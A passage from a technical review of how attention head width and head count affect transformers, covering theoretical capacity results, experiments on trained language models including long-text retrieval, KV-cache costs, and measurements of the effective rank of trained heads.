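| 8 | 64 | 1 | 8 |
| 16 | 32 | about 1 | about 16 |

One head needs eight times the total key width of eight heads. Splitting the keys among more than eight heads brings no further benefit, because labels resemble each other by chance even without contamination, so every head needs a width of order log m however few items it handles.

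The factor of eight is approximate, because the formula leaves out smaller noise terms that matter more for small heads. The single head in the table is also impractical. A QK circuit in a model of width 64 has rank at most 64, so key width beyond 64 adds nothing. The single head would already be at this limit even if a unit were just one dimension. Several heads can use a total key width above the model width, because each has its own QK circuit.

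Adler points out that his single-head requirement applies only to this way of choosing the weights, so it is not a lower bound for every single head. Because one head cannot use more key width than d_model, the counting argument limits it to d_model² / log m relations, up to a constant. Nobody has shown that a single head must do worse than several when the number of relations is between d_model and that limit.

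For graphs in which items have several targets, Adler splits the arrows into groups of at most d_model, the model width, so that no two arrows in a group share a source or a target. Each group gets its own head, so the number of heads grows with m′/d_model, where m′ is the number of arrows.

Ordinary softmax attention makes the theoretical advantage smaller. It divides the scores by √d_k, which leaves a gap of about ½√d_k between the right target and the others. This gap must exceed log ℓ for the right target to get nearly all the weight among ℓ items, so every head needs a width of order (log ℓ)², however few items it serves. Adler's construction then needs a total key width of order (m/d_model)(log m)². By his formulas, one head needs about (m/d_model) / log m times this width. In the example, that factor is 8 / 6.2, or about 1.3, and the unknown constants could easily cancel this advantage.

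### What trained layers need

Adler also trained the simplified layer, to see whether gradient descent needs the key width that the theory predicts. He used random permutations of 64 to 512 items, model widths of 16, 32 and 64, and 1 to 64 heads. The item vectors were random and frozen, so training could change only the query and key matrices and the threshold. The contexts had 16 items. For each setting, he looked for the smallest D_K at which the average F1 score over ten runs reached 0.99. (F1 combines the share of arrows found with the share of reported arrows that are correct.)

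Performance rose sharply within a narrow range of D_K, and the smallest sufficient width followed

D_K ≈ 1.19 · m log m / d_model

with an R² of 0.944. Without the three settings in which the model width is smallest relative to log m, where the theory does not apply, the factor is 0.966 and R² is 0.992. The best head count was roughly 1.65 · m/d_model − 6.64, a looser fit with an R² of 0.824. For 512 items and model width 64, the two formulas give a total key width of about 59 (taking the logarithm as natural) and six or seven heads. A single head never reached 0.99 in this setting at any of the widths Adler tried.

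The best heads were narrow, with widths from 5 to 24. Adler gives the median as 11, although the twelve values he lists have a median of 8. When he kept 128 items and raised the number of targets per item from 1 to 16, the required D_K grew in proportion to the number of arrows, and the best head count also rose.

Three variants bring the layer closer to a real transformer. In the first, each head applies a softmax and the layer sums the heads' attention weights. The layer then needs a larger D_K, but several heads still do better than one whenever there are many more items than dimensions.

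The second variant adds value vectors, and the layer has to retrieve a message from the target item. With 64 items at model width 16, a single head's error stayed high at every key width, while four or more heads reduced it sharply. At model width 32, a single head was competitive and sometimes had lower error than 16 very narrow heads, but four or eight heads reached the lowest error. The advantage of several heads depends on how crowded the item vectors are, as the theory predicts.

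The third is a complete transformer layer with a small feed-forward part. It uses GPT-2 small's frozen token vectors for 6,144 common tokens. Each token has a fixed successor that the layer must memorize. The input contains 16 pairs of tokens and a query token, and the layer has to find the pair that contains the query's successor and output the other token in that pair. Each pair occupies a single position, so the layer never needs to attend to two positions. Adler compared one, two, four and eight heads at total key widths from 64 to 512, with seven runs each.

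Dividing the width among several heads gave higher accuracy at every total key width. Four or eight heads were usually best and came close to perfect accuracy at a total width of 512, but at a total width of 64, eight heads of width 8 did worse than fewer, wider heads. With a single head of width 256 or 512, some runs collapsed to zero accuracy and the rest stopped at about 0.81. This is strong evidence that several heads help in a realistic layer, but it does not isolate storage capacity. The collapsed runs point to a training problem, and a single head might be harder to train even where suitable weights exist.

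These experiments all use a single layer and artificial relations, so they don't show how many arbitrary relations a language model's attention layers have to store, or how many the feed-forward layers store instead.

### Tasks that need several separate selections

Interference between stored relations is one reason to use several heads. Another, closer to the original argument for multi-head attention, is that an output may depend on several tokens. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* how inefficient a transformer with too few heads can be at such a task.

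The simplest example of the task is to read a list of numbers and output the sum of the largest and the smallest. In general, the target combines D features, each of which is the smallest value that some function takes over a set of positions, and the example has D = 2. With D heads, each head can find one feature, and a width of 2 per head is enough. The number of parameters needed in the feed-forward networks before and after attention then grows as a fixed power of 1/ε, where ε is the largest allowed error. This power does not depend on the input length.

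With s heads of width r, where s is less than D, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as (1/ε)^k, with

k = (n/4 − s − D + 1) / ((r + 1)s + 1) − 1

for an input of n tokens. For the largest-plus-smallest task on 1,000 numbers, a single head of width 8 gives k = 23.8. Reducing the error by a factor of ten would then multiply the number of parameters by about 10²⁴.

The proof shows that at least one feature is not the main focus of any head. Among the many inputs that differ in this feature, two must produce almost the same attention output even though their correct answers differ. The feed-forward network must turn the tiny difference between these outputs into different answers, and with bounded weights it can do so only if the network is very large.

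Widening the single head does help. If its width is 64 instead of 8, k falls to about 2.8, and at width 128 it is below 1. Yu and colleagues also show that one head can copy the whole input into a single vector if the head's width is at least the input's length times the number of entries per token. The feed-forward network can then compute the answer efficiently. But two heads of width 2 can do the same task at any input length, so adding a second head takes much less total width than widening a single one.

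To test the theorem, they trained single-layer models to add up four different maxima over inputs of 8 to 128 tokens. With fewer than four heads, the error grew with input length. With four heads, the error fell to around one millionth of the target's variance. In the main experiment, each head had a fixed width, so models with more heads were also larger. But the trend was similar when they held the total width at about 32, and a larger parameter budget can't explain that result.

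The experiments on real data are harder to interpret. In a search task with web passages, longer inputs reduced accuracy only in models with up to about 12 heads. In an image classification task, this effect disappeared beyond about 10 heads. Both experiments kept head width fixed and widened the model with each added head, so they do not separate the effect of head count from that of model size.

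### Memorizing whole inputs

In other storage tasks, the product of head count and head width matters more than the division between them. Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, asked how many complete inputs a layer can memorize, each with its own arbitrary answer. For inputs of n tokens and h heads of width r, they proved that it can memorize at least

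h · (min(n, r) − 1) + 1

examples. This is the result mentioned earlier, by which narrow heads lose almost nothing if there are proportionally more of them. With a width budget of 512 and inputs of 128 tokens, 16 heads of width 32 can memorize at least 497 examples, and 4 heads of width 128 at least 509. For a single head of width 512, the guarantee is only 128 examples, because the formula gives no credit for width beyond the length of the input.

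The proof adds heads one at a time, and each new head handles r − 1 new examples (or n − 1, if the input is shorter than the head is wide). On examples that earlier heads already handle, the new head's softmax is saturated, with nearly all its weight on one token, so the new head has little effect on them. Here again, the examples can be split among the heads because each head has its own softmax.

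The theorem assumes that the token vectors of each input are linearly independent, and that any n of the query vectors are too. Mahdavi and colleagues consider these assumptions better suited to continuous data such as images than to language. The formula is also only a lower bound on what a layer can store, so it does not prove that widening a head beyond n adds nothing, though their experiments on synthetic data likewise showed no gain beyond that width.

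Adler cautions that his results and theirs do not imply each other. A memorized example has one answer for one complete input, but his graph must be correct in every context, and a few hundred items already allow an astronomical number of contexts.

### Storing facts in the OV circuit

Adler's task tests only the queries and keys. In *Paying Attention to Facts*, Wong (2025) studied a task in which the value and output matrices matter more. The layer reads a subject and a predicate, such as "Astrid" and "born in", and has to produce the object, "Singapore". Wong arranged all the facts in a three-dimensional table, with one axis each for subjects, predicates and objects, and used the table's rank to measure how much there is to store. One example has eight facts but a rank of only 5, partly because two of its three people live in the country where they were born, so the facts overlap.

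He defines a similar table for the layer's outputs and estimates its rank as at least

d_model + h · d_v

where d_v is the width of each head's values. The first term comes from a direct path that bypasses attention. The estimate depends only on the product of head count and value width, so it gives no reason to prefer either narrow or wide heads. It is also not a theorem, because Wong assumes, without proof, that the heads' contributions hardly overlap.

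The estimate does not include the width of queries and keys. The input has only two tokens, so a head only has to divide its attention between subject and predicate, and the OV circuits store the facts. Adler's task, by contrast, consists entirely of finding the target among many items.

Wong trained very small layers, with at most four heads and widths of at most 6, on random databases of up to 200 facts. At the same combined width of keys and values, layers with wider values and narrower keys memorized more. The rank estimate predicted capacity only under a strict definition of success. When the correct object only had to get the highest score, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could store databases with an estimated rank of 80. When it had to get a probability of at least 0.95, a layer could store a database of about one to two times its own estimated rank. Choosing the highest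 score is another nonlinear step that can turn a low-rank table into a high-rank one, so rank alone does not limit the number of facts. Wong notes that nobody has yet tested whether these patterns hold in larger models.

### Comparing vectors and looking up pairs

These results are compatible with the proofs that narrow heads cannot replace a wide one in nearest-neighbor search, because the tasks differ in what the QK circuit has to contain.

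Suppose each of the 512 random vectors in 64 dimensions from the earlier example should attend to a copy of itself. One head of width 64 can do this with the identity matrix as its QK circuit. The score is 1 for a match and typically about 0.125 in magnitude for any other pair, a factor of eight. If eight heads of width 8 take eight directions each, a match scores about 0.125 in each head and other pairs about 0.044, a factor of less than three, so each head's comparisons are less reliable.

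Now suppose that each item should attend to a randomly chosen partner. The identity matrix doesn't help, because an item's vector contains no information about its partner's. The layer has to store about 3,875 bits of arbitrary information, but the heads can divide this task by item instead of by direction. Each head stores the partners of some items and produces only low scores for the rest. This division loses nothing, because no decision requires combining partial scores from several heads.

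Narrow heads could also store "attend to your own copy" item by item, as one permutation among many. But that would work only for the 512 items they were trained on, while the wide head also matches copies of vectors it wasn't trained on. Nearest-neighbor search is harder still, because the query may point in any direction and the margin between candidates is often small. No list of stored pairs covers all possible queries, so narrow heads can't divide the work by item.

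The task of Yu and colleagues requires the layer to make several selections at once, which takes several heads, though each can be very narrow. It belongs to neither type, because its features are easy to find and nothing arbitrary has to be stored.

Head width and head count are therefore separate resources, and the best way to divide a fixed budget between them depends on the mix of tasks. Adler regards GPT-3's 96 heads per layer as consistent with his theory. But GPT-3 has a model width of 12,288, so under the customary rule each head has a width of 128, several times the 5 to 24 that his experiments favored. The larger vocabulary and the softmax could explain some of this difference, since both increase the width that his construction needs. His trained layers also did not need wide heads for general comparisons, because their only task was to look up stored pairs.

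## How does head width affect trained language models?

Theory doesn't establish which mix of tasks language requires, so researchers have trained models with different head widths and compared them. When the parameter count is fixed, average prediction error hardly changes over a broad middle range of widths, but it rises if heads become very few or very narrow. Head width may matter more for retrieval from long texts. In one recent comparison, models with the widest heads had the best average scores, although results varied a lot between training runs.

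### Early comparisons at a fixed budget

Vaswani and colleagues split a total width of 512 in five ways, from one head of width 512 to 32 heads of width 16. They scored the models' English-to-German translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. *Talking-Heads Attention* (2020) reports a similar comparison for T5, a model that learns to fill in deleted stretches of text, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained BERT-large with 8, 16 and 32 heads. All three studies held the parameter count fixed.

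| Head width | Translation, BLEU (Vaswani and colleagues) | T5, log-perplexity, lower is better (*Talking-Heads Attention*) | BERT-large, SQuAD F1 (Bhojanapalli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 24.9 | – | – |
| 128 | 25.5 | 1.695 | 90.89 |
| 64 | 25.8 | 1.678 | 90.61 |
| 32 | 25.8 | 1.669 | 90.45 |
| 16 | 25.4 | 1.682 | – |

A single head is clearly worse for translation, and heads of width 16 are somewhat worse than those of width 32. Between these extremes, the differences are small and the studies disagree. On SQuAD, a test of finding answers to questions in a passage, BERT-large did best with heads of width 128, but T5 did worst with that width, scoring 89.88 compared with 91.04 at width 32. *SAS* (2025) tested a model of width 768 with 1 to 96 heads, apparently following the customary rule, which would keep the parameter count fixed. Perplexity fell from 6.08 with one head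 to 5.82 with 12 heads, and rose again with more.

*Talking-Heads Attention* suggests that very narrow heads do worse because their keys are too short to produce a good matching signal. Its main proposal is to let heads exchange information. Before the softmax, each head's score becomes a learned weighted sum of all heads' scores, and a second step mixes the attention patterns after the softmax. With 48 heads of width 16, this adds only 4,608 parameters per attention layer and lowers T5's log-perplexity from 1.682 to 1.603. With this mixing, the loss keeps falling as heads become narrower, at least down to width 16. In a version of BERT, even 768 heads of width 1 matched or beat every other division into heads on two tests.

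This supports the idea that low rank limits narrow heads. The first mixing step adds up the narrow dot products before the softmax, so a single attention pattern can use the combined width of all the heads. But rank can't be the full explanation, because with 24 heads, mixing only after the softmax helped more than mixing only before it.

### When wider heads add parameters

Comparisons with a fixed head count mostly favor wider heads, as one would expect when the wider model is also larger. When Vaswani and colleagues kept 8 heads and reduced the width of the keys from 64 to 16, BLEU fell from 25.8 to 25.1 and the parameter count from 65 million to 58 million. Their 32-head model also has keys of width 16 but reached 25.4, so additional heads recovered some of the loss.

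Bhojanapalli and colleagues varied head width and head count separately in models of width 512. With 8 heads, widening each head from 32 to 256 raised the SQuAD score from 88.53 to 90.33 and the parameter count from 130 million to 218 million. With heads of width 128, going from 8 to 32 heads raised the score from 89.60 to 90.95 and the parameter count from 168 million to 319 million.

Two models in these series have 218 million parameters each, one with 8 heads of width 256 and the other with 16 heads of width 128. Their SQuAD scores are 90.33 and 90.43, a difference well within the reported variation. Both score 83.9% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At this size, doubling the head width gave no advantage over doubling the head count.

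Bhojanapalli and colleagues argued from the same experiments that wider heads allow a narrower model. Their model of width 512, with 32 heads of width 128, slightly outperformed the standard BERT-large, which has a model width of 1,024 and 16 heads of width 64. But BERT-large with 8 heads of width 128 scored 90.89, almost the same as the narrower model's 90.95. Most of the narrower model's advantage in accuracy therefore disappears when both models have heads of the same width, though it is still useful where the length of the token vectors matters.

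They also trained language models of width 256 with 4 to 70 heads of width 32, and found lower perplexity than in standard models with similar parameter counts and widths of up to 512. The texts were up to 256 tokens long, so these heads were far narrower than their representation theorem requires, and the gain must come from something else. The larger width budget is a likely source, since 70 heads of width 32 have a budget of 2,240, almost nine times the model width.

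*Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) concludes from experiments on small models that narrowing the heads is a better way to save parameters than removing heads, because it raises the loss less. One series of models had 8 heads of varying width, and the other had 1 to 32 heads of width 64. The model width always equaled head count times head width, so the parameter count varied within each series. Models with the same model width were the same size in both series. For example, 8 heads of width 32 and 4 heads of width 64 both give a model width of 256.

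### Retrieval from long texts

These early models read at most a few hundred tokens at a time. Tokui and colleagues asked whether the division into heads matters more when a model has to find information in a long text. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch, with heads of width 128, 256 or 512. The width budget was twice the model width, or 2,048 in the smaller models and 4,096 in the larger ones. Four query heads always shared one key-value head. Because the budget was fixed at each model size, the parameter count was the same for all three head widths.

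Only a quarter of the layers differed between the models. In the other layers, every model had heads of width 256, and tokens could attend only to the most recent 512 tokens. The experiment therefore tests the width of the heads that can attend to the whole text.

Training began with 100 billion tokens in sequences of 4,096, followed by 8 billion tokens in sequences of 262,144. The 3B models then underwent supervised fine-tuning on another billion tokens of example conversations and long documents. Tokui and colleagues tested them on RULER, a benchmark with 13 tasks, including finding hidden sentences, tracking variables and answering questions. They used 100 examples per task at each of seven text lengths from about 4,000 to 262,000 tokens. The table gives average scores out of 100. The first three columns of scores are from before fine-tuning.

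| Head width | Query heads per layer (0.6B / 3B) | 0.6B, each of three runs | 0.6B, mean | 3B | 3B after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16 / 32 | 25.5, 40.1, 28.2 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 |
| 256 | 8 / 16 | 38.0, 37.1, 31.3 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 |
| 512 | 4 / 8 | 40.8, 47.3, 35.6 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 |

Heads of width 512 had the highest average score at every text length and both model sizes, before and after fine-tuning, though not the highest score on every task. All models scored lower on longer texts. At 262,144 tokens, the 3B models scored 14.6, 16.8 and 23.9 before fine-tuning, from the narrowest heads to the widest.

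The consistent ordering is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. The best 0.6B run with heads of width 128 scored higher than the worst run with heads of width 512, and three runs per width are too few to rule out chance. Each 3B model is a single run. Nearly all of the 15-point gain at that size comes from increasing the width from 256 to 512, while going from 128 to 256 adds less than one point. Such uneven gains would be strange if width had a steady effect, and run-to-run variation could explain part of the unevenness.

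The models encode position by rotating 64 dimensions of each query and key, regardless of head width. This leaves 64 unrotated dimensions for comparing content in a head of width 128, and 448 in a head of width 512. In the 0.6B model, a layer with 16 narrow heads has 1,024 unrotated dimensions in total, compared with 1,792 for a layer with 4 wide heads. Part of the wide heads' advantage could therefore come from having more dimensions that don't encode position, rather than from head width itself.

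Tokui and colleagues also trained 0.6B models in which queries and keys had a different width from values. Both versions had 8 query heads, the same parameter count and the same memory for keys and values. The mean score was 37.8 with queries and keys of width 512 and values of width 128. With the widths reversed, it was 31.3, about the same as when queries, keys and values all had width 128. The extra width therefore seems to help mainly with finding the right tokens rather than carrying their content. This would be expected if retrieval resembles nearest-neighbor search, where the QK circuit needs high rank.

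Other measures hardly changed with head width. After the first training stage, the losses of the 3B models were 1.705, 1.704 and 1.700 in order of width. After fine-tuning, their average accuracy on eight tests with short texts was 49.7%, 48.6% and 50.5%. Head width can have a large effect on retrieval but a tiny effect on loss because the loss averages over all tokens, and most tokens are predictable without information from far back in the text. This may be why older studies, which measured loss or used short texts, found so little difference.

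### What changed inside the models

Tokui and colleagues counted *retrieval heads*, which they identified by a score for how reliably a head attends to the hidden text while the model copies it. After long-text training, the 0.6B models with heads of width 128, 256 and 512 had on average 7.0, 8.3 and 6.3 retrieval heads out of 96, 48 and 24 full-attention heads. The counts were similar, but the share of retrieval heads rose from about 7% to 26%. Because each wide head has more parameters, the models with wide heads used a much larger part of their attention parameters for retrieval.

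Most of these heads existed before the long-text training. For this comparison, Tokui and colleagues sharpened the attention of the models from before that training by multiplying the query at position p by log(4000 + p) / log 4000, which is about 1.5 at the end of the longest texts. With this adjustment, the models with the widest heads had 5.0 retrieval heads on average, and those with the narrowest had 4.0.

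Next, they repeated the long-text training of the 0.6B models with the query, key, value and output matrices frozen, so that only the remaining 83% of the parameters could change. The gains in RULER score were as follows:

| Head width | Gain from training with frozen attention matrices | Further gain when all parameters train |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | −0.01 | 2.19 |
| 256 | 3.97 | 1.85 |
| 512 | 7.35 | 2.32 |

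The first column compares the frozen models with the sharpened models from before long-text training. The second compares full training with frozen training. On average, the benefit of wide heads therefore did not depend on changing their matrices during long-text training. Tokui and colleagues suggest that wide heads help the other components, such as the feed-forward layers, adapt to long texts. One possible reason is that a wide head's scores depend on more directions of the token vectors, so changes elsewhere in the model have more ways to affect where the head attends.

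Individual runs also varied widely around these averages. One model with heads of width 128 gained 7.1 points from frozen training, while another lost 5.1. One model with heads of width 512 gained only 1.6. Attention patterns can still change when the matrices are frozen, because the token vectors and the normalization of queries and keys are not fixed.

Simple properties of the attention patterns did not explain the advantage. Attention became more concentrated during long-text training at every head width, but it was about equally concentrated at widths 256 and 512, even though their retrieval scores differed. The models whose ranking of tokens changed most during training also did not consistently have the best scores.

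Tokui and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the token vectors of models with wider heads generally had a higher effective rank, even before long-text training. Effective rank is exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all singular values. It is high when the vectors spread evenly over many directions. The finding is only a correlation and doesn't show that a higher effective rank causes better retrieval.

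### Is each head a separate search?

Even if wider heads compare tokens better, having more heads may help a model discover what to compare. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, propose that each head searches independently for a useful attention pattern during training, so more heads make it more likely that one of them finds it. For illustration, suppose each head independently has a 5% chance of finding the pattern by a certain point in training. The probability that at least one head finds it is then 34% with 8 heads and 81% with 32.

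The hypothesis comes from how small models learn a task with a known solution. The model reads 16 random bits and must output 16 more. Each output bit depends on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training, is odd or even. Any two of the three bits give no information about the answer, so a head gets little guidance until it is close to the full pattern. The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly each time the model learned another output bit. At one drop, two heads went from nearly uniform attention to attending to the correct positions. When Baherwani and colleagues artificially raised the attention scores of the correct positions, the model learned the task almost at once, which shows that finding the pattern was the slow part.

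Their second task uses cellular automata, in which each cell in a row has a next state that depends on its own current state and those of its two neighbors. The model has to infer the update rule from earlier rows and then apply it.

In one experiment, Baherwani and colleagues added heads of width 4, 8 or 16 and let the model width grow, so the parameter count was not fixed. More heads lowered the loss on both the bit task and cellular automata. At a given head count, wider heads also lowered the loss on cellular automata, perhaps because a head must be wide enough to hold information about the rule. In a second experiment, they kept the model width at 128 and divided it among 1 to 128 heads, which kept the number of attention parameters fixed. Even with 128 heads of width 1, the model learned the bit task quickly, but it learned cellular automata much more slowly than a model with fewer,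 wider heads. They conclude that many narrow heads work best, provided the heads are above a minimum width that depends on the task.

The results fit the search hypothesis but don't establish it. More heads also let a layer represent more separate patterns, and the experiments don't distinguish this from a better chance of finding any one pattern. The number of retrieval heads Tokui and colleagues found is also hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the hypothesis. If every head had the same independent chance of becoming a retrieval head, the models with 96 heads should have about four times as many as those with 24, but the numbers were nearly equal. Perhaps a wide head is more likely to become a retrieval head, or training stops producing them once a few exist.

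Baherwani and colleagues used two tasks in which the right place to attend depends on position, so a head doesn't need to compare the content of tokens. They caution that attention patterns that depend on content may behave differently. Wider heads appear to help with retrieval from a long text, which does depend on content.

### Hardware and memory

Tokui and colleagues cite the reports on Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 4 to show that developers customarily keep head width constant as models grow. This convention is not evidence that the chosen width gives the best quality, because developers also consider speed and memory when choosing it.

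At a fixed budget, very narrow heads are slower even though the number of multiplications is the same. In *Talking-Heads Attention*, a T5 training step took 0.14 seconds with 6 heads of width 128 and 0.21 seconds with 48 heads of width 16. Current chips are most efficient at multiplying large matrices, and more heads mean more attention patterns to compute and normalize. Very wide heads also have practical problems. Tokui and colleagues stopped at width 512 and say that going further would require more efficient methods of computing attention. Having few heads can also make it harder to divide the work among several chips, since a common method is to give each chip different heads.

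For long texts, the main concern is the *KV cache*, the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. For one text, its size in bytes is

layers × tokens × key-value heads × (key width + value width) × bytes per number

In the 3B models of Tokui and colleagues, each of the ten full-attention layers caches 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 262,144-token text takes up about 10.7 gigabytes at every head width tested. Doubling the width without reducing the number of heads would double the cache.

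*Multi-head latent attention*, a design introduced by DeepSeek, stores a compressed vector for each token, shared across heads, instead of separate keys and values for every head. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the example of a model with a head width of 128 and a compressed vector of width 512. During text generation, each head works directly with the compressed vectors, which quadruples the arithmetic of attention but greatly reduces the cache. The content part of the QK circuit still has a rank of at most 128, even though the comparison runs over 512 dimensions, because the content part of each head's queries passes through 128 dimensions.

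Wider heads may also be easier to shrink after training. Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, developed a method that removes dimensions from the queries, keys and values of a trained model. Rotary position encoding rotates the dimensions of queries and keys in pairs, so the method removes whole pairs and keeps those in which queries and keys are largest on sample texts. They trained three models of about 245 million parameters, one with 4 heads of width 256, one with 8 of width 128 and one with 16 of width 64. All three had similar perplexity before compression, but those with wider heads lost less performance when the method removed many dimensions.

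Tenison and colleagues attribute this to the greater choice of pairs within each head. A head of width 256 has 128 pairs, while a head of width 64 has only 32. This gives developers who expect to compress a model later a reason to prefer wider heads, even if wider heads don't improve quality at full size.

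## How much of its width does a trained head use?

Head width only sets a ceiling on the rank of a head's circuits, and a trained head may stay far below it. If a head of width 128 relies on only 20 directions, its width overstates its capacity, and a designer could perhaps make it narrower without making the model worse. Measurements of trained heads seem to conflict, largely because researchers measured different matrices and used different formulas. Every head in GPT-2 small has weight matrices of full rank, while in three newer models about a third of the dimensions account for most of the size of a typical QK circuit. The other dimensions can still matter, since removing half of the dimensions from a trained model ruined its output in one test.

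A head can "use" a dimension in at least three senses: the dimension may be present in the weights; the queries, keys and values may vary along it on real text; or a particular task may depend on it. A head can use many dimensions in one sense and few in another.

### Two formulas for effective rank

Effective rank takes into account how strongly each direction affects the output, whereas ordinary rank counts a direction that barely matters the same as the strongest one. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. The input directions are all at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions. The strength of each piece is called its singular value.

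Suppose a head of width 4 has a QK circuit with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, so its rank is 4. The entropy formula that Tokui and colleagues used takes each value's share of the total, here 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and gives an effective rank of 3.36. The effective rank would be exactly 4 if all four values were equal, and close to 1 if one were much larger than the rest.

Under the energy formula, the effective rank is the number of largest singular values whose squares together reach a chosen share of the total of all the squares. Here the squares are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22. The first two make up 91% of this, so the effective rank is 2 at a 90% threshold, 3 at 95% and 4 at 99%.

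Squaring gives more weight to the strong directions, so the energy formula usually gives the lower figure at common thresholds. The threshold is a convention, and the theory of attention gives no reason to prefer 90%.

### Full-rank matrices and concentrated circuits

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the singular values of the query, key, value and output matrices of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. All 576 matrices have the maximum possible rank of 64, although a few singular values are close to zero. The average effective rank, calculated with the entropy formula, is also fairly close to 64, but some heads have noticeably lower values.

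*The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured whole QK circuits, instead of separate matrices, in every layer of three small open models. It used the energy formula with a threshold of 90%.

| Model | Head width | Mean effective rank of QK circuit (90% of energy) | Share of head width |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 64 | 21.2 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 64 | 20.0 | 31% |
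| Gemma 3-4B-IT | 256 | 70.2 | 27% |

Heads use a similar share of their directions at both widths, so Gemma's heads, which are four times as wide, use more than three times as many directions. This is evidence against the idea that a head needs only a small, fixed number of directions and leaves the rest unused. But Gemma is also a much larger model with longer token vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of head width.

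Effective rank also varies widely between heads. In Gemma, 3 of the 136 circuits have an effective rank of 10 or less. One of them, in the first layer, has an effective rank of 1. Qasim and colleagues link this to the tendency of some heads to put most of their attention on the first token of a text.

These figures look much lower than those for GPT-2 small, but the difference in method could explain most of the gap. Take a head of width 64 whose query and key matrices both have singular values that fall from 1 to 0.25, each smaller than the last by the same factor. If the strongest directions of the two matrices line up, the singular values of the QK circuit are the squares of these numbers and fall from 1 to about 0.06. The effective rank of this one head then depends on the measurement:

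| What is measured | Entropy formula | 90% of energy |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key matrix alone | 59 | 43 |
| QK circuit | 49 | 26 |

A researcher could report that the head uses 92% of its width or 41% of it, and both statements would be correct.

The QK circuit is a better measure of how many directions affect where a head attends than the query matrix alone. In a model without rotary position encoding, such as GPT-2, multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by a matching inverse leaves every attention score unchanged. A suitable choice of invertible matrix gives the query matrix 64 equal singular values, whatever the head does, and moves all the unevenness into the key matrix. A high effective rank of the query matrix is therefore weak evidence that many directions affect attention.

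Even the QK circuit's singular values are partly arbitrary. The normalization step before attention multiplies each entry of a token's vector by a learned factor, and one can move these factors into the weight matrices without changing the model's output. Yamagiwa and colleagues made adjustments of this kind to GPT-2 small and recomputed a singular-value-based measure of how strongly heads are connected. Only 16 of the 60 strongest connections before the adjustments were still among the strongest afterwards. Qasim and colleagues leave normalization and position encoding out of their formula for the QK circuit, so including them might also change their figures.

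### From weights to activations

A head's response to a direction depends on both the direction's singular value and how much the token vectors vary along it. Suppose the key matrix has a singular value of 10 for one direction and 1 for another, and that the token vectors vary by 0.1 along the first and by 10 along the second. The keys then vary by 1 because of the first direction and by 10 because of the second, even though the second has the smaller singular value. Yamagiwa and colleagues similarly note that the overall size of a weight matrix reflects its average effect on inputs spread evenly in all directions, whereas the token vectors in transformers are not spread evenly.

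One can avoid this problem by measuring the queries, keys and values that a head computes on real text, but the result depends on the text. Twenty tokens produce twenty value vectors, which span at most twenty dimensions however wide the head is. A longer text on a narrow subject may also leave unused many directions that a different text would use.

The spread of activations can change even if the weights do not. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) used prefix tuning, which freezes the model and trains a few extra keys and values in each layer that all tokens can attend to. The added values can point in any direction, whereas ordinary values are products of token vectors and the value matrix. The paper reports that prefix tuning raised the effective rank of the model's representations by about 20% compared with full fine-tuning and low-rank weight updates, which both change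 the weights. Prefix tuning was also more accurate than either method on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Because the rank was measured on the model's representations, it doesn't show how much of its width any one head used, but it does suggest that a frozen model can work with a wider range of directions than its ordinary inputs produce.

A component can also hold most of the energy and still have little effect on attention. Suppose all keys in a text share a component of length 10 and differ only by individual components of length 3 at right angles to it. The shared component holds 100/109, or 92%, of the energy, so the effective rank at a 90% threshold is 1. But it adds the same amount to every score for a given query, which does not change the softmax output, so the attention pattern depends only on the remaining 8%. Subtracting the average key before computing the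 effective rank would avoid the mistake in this example. Rotary encoding complicates this correction because it rotates the shared component by a different angle at each position, so that component can affect attention.

Tokui and colleagues found that the token vectors, which are the input to the heads, had a higher effective rank in models with wider heads. This doesn't show that the wider heads used more of their own dimensions.

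### How many directions does one task need?

A single task may need very few directions, and experiments with *filter heads* help to explain why. These heads pick out the items in a list that meet a condition, such as being a fruit. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, found them in the middle layers of Llama-70B. They recorded a head's query at the end of a prompt where the task was to find the fruit in a list, and inserted it into a second prompt where the task was to find the vehicle in a different list. The head then attended to the fruit in the second list.

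Changing one head often did not alter the model's answer, because other heads compensated. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a small set of heads to change together. When they replaced all of these heads' queries, the model preferred the item that met the transplanted condition in 86% of cases. The transfer still worked about 80% of the time when the second list contained seven other items.

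In each of these heads, the query encodes the condition. Each item's score is the dot product of its key with that query, so only one direction in key space affects the scores as long as the question stays the same. Position encoding hardly changes this, because the heads depend little on position. The same is true of any head with a fixed query, whatever its width, so researchers who test a head on a single question will find that it needs few directions partly because they didn't vary the question.

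The width a head needs therefore depends on the variety of its queries. Sen Sharma and colleagues identified a set of heads using object categories, and the same heads also transferred conditions about people's professions in 84% of cases, the country of a landmark in 58%, nationality in 50% and rhyming words in only 4%. Related conditions may share directions, but a head that handles many unrelated ones needs more of its width than any single condition requires. The queries also appear to contain more than the condition, since transfer worked slightly better after averaging over prompts that differed only in the position of the correct item. Sen Sharma and colleagues think this is because averaging removes information about order.

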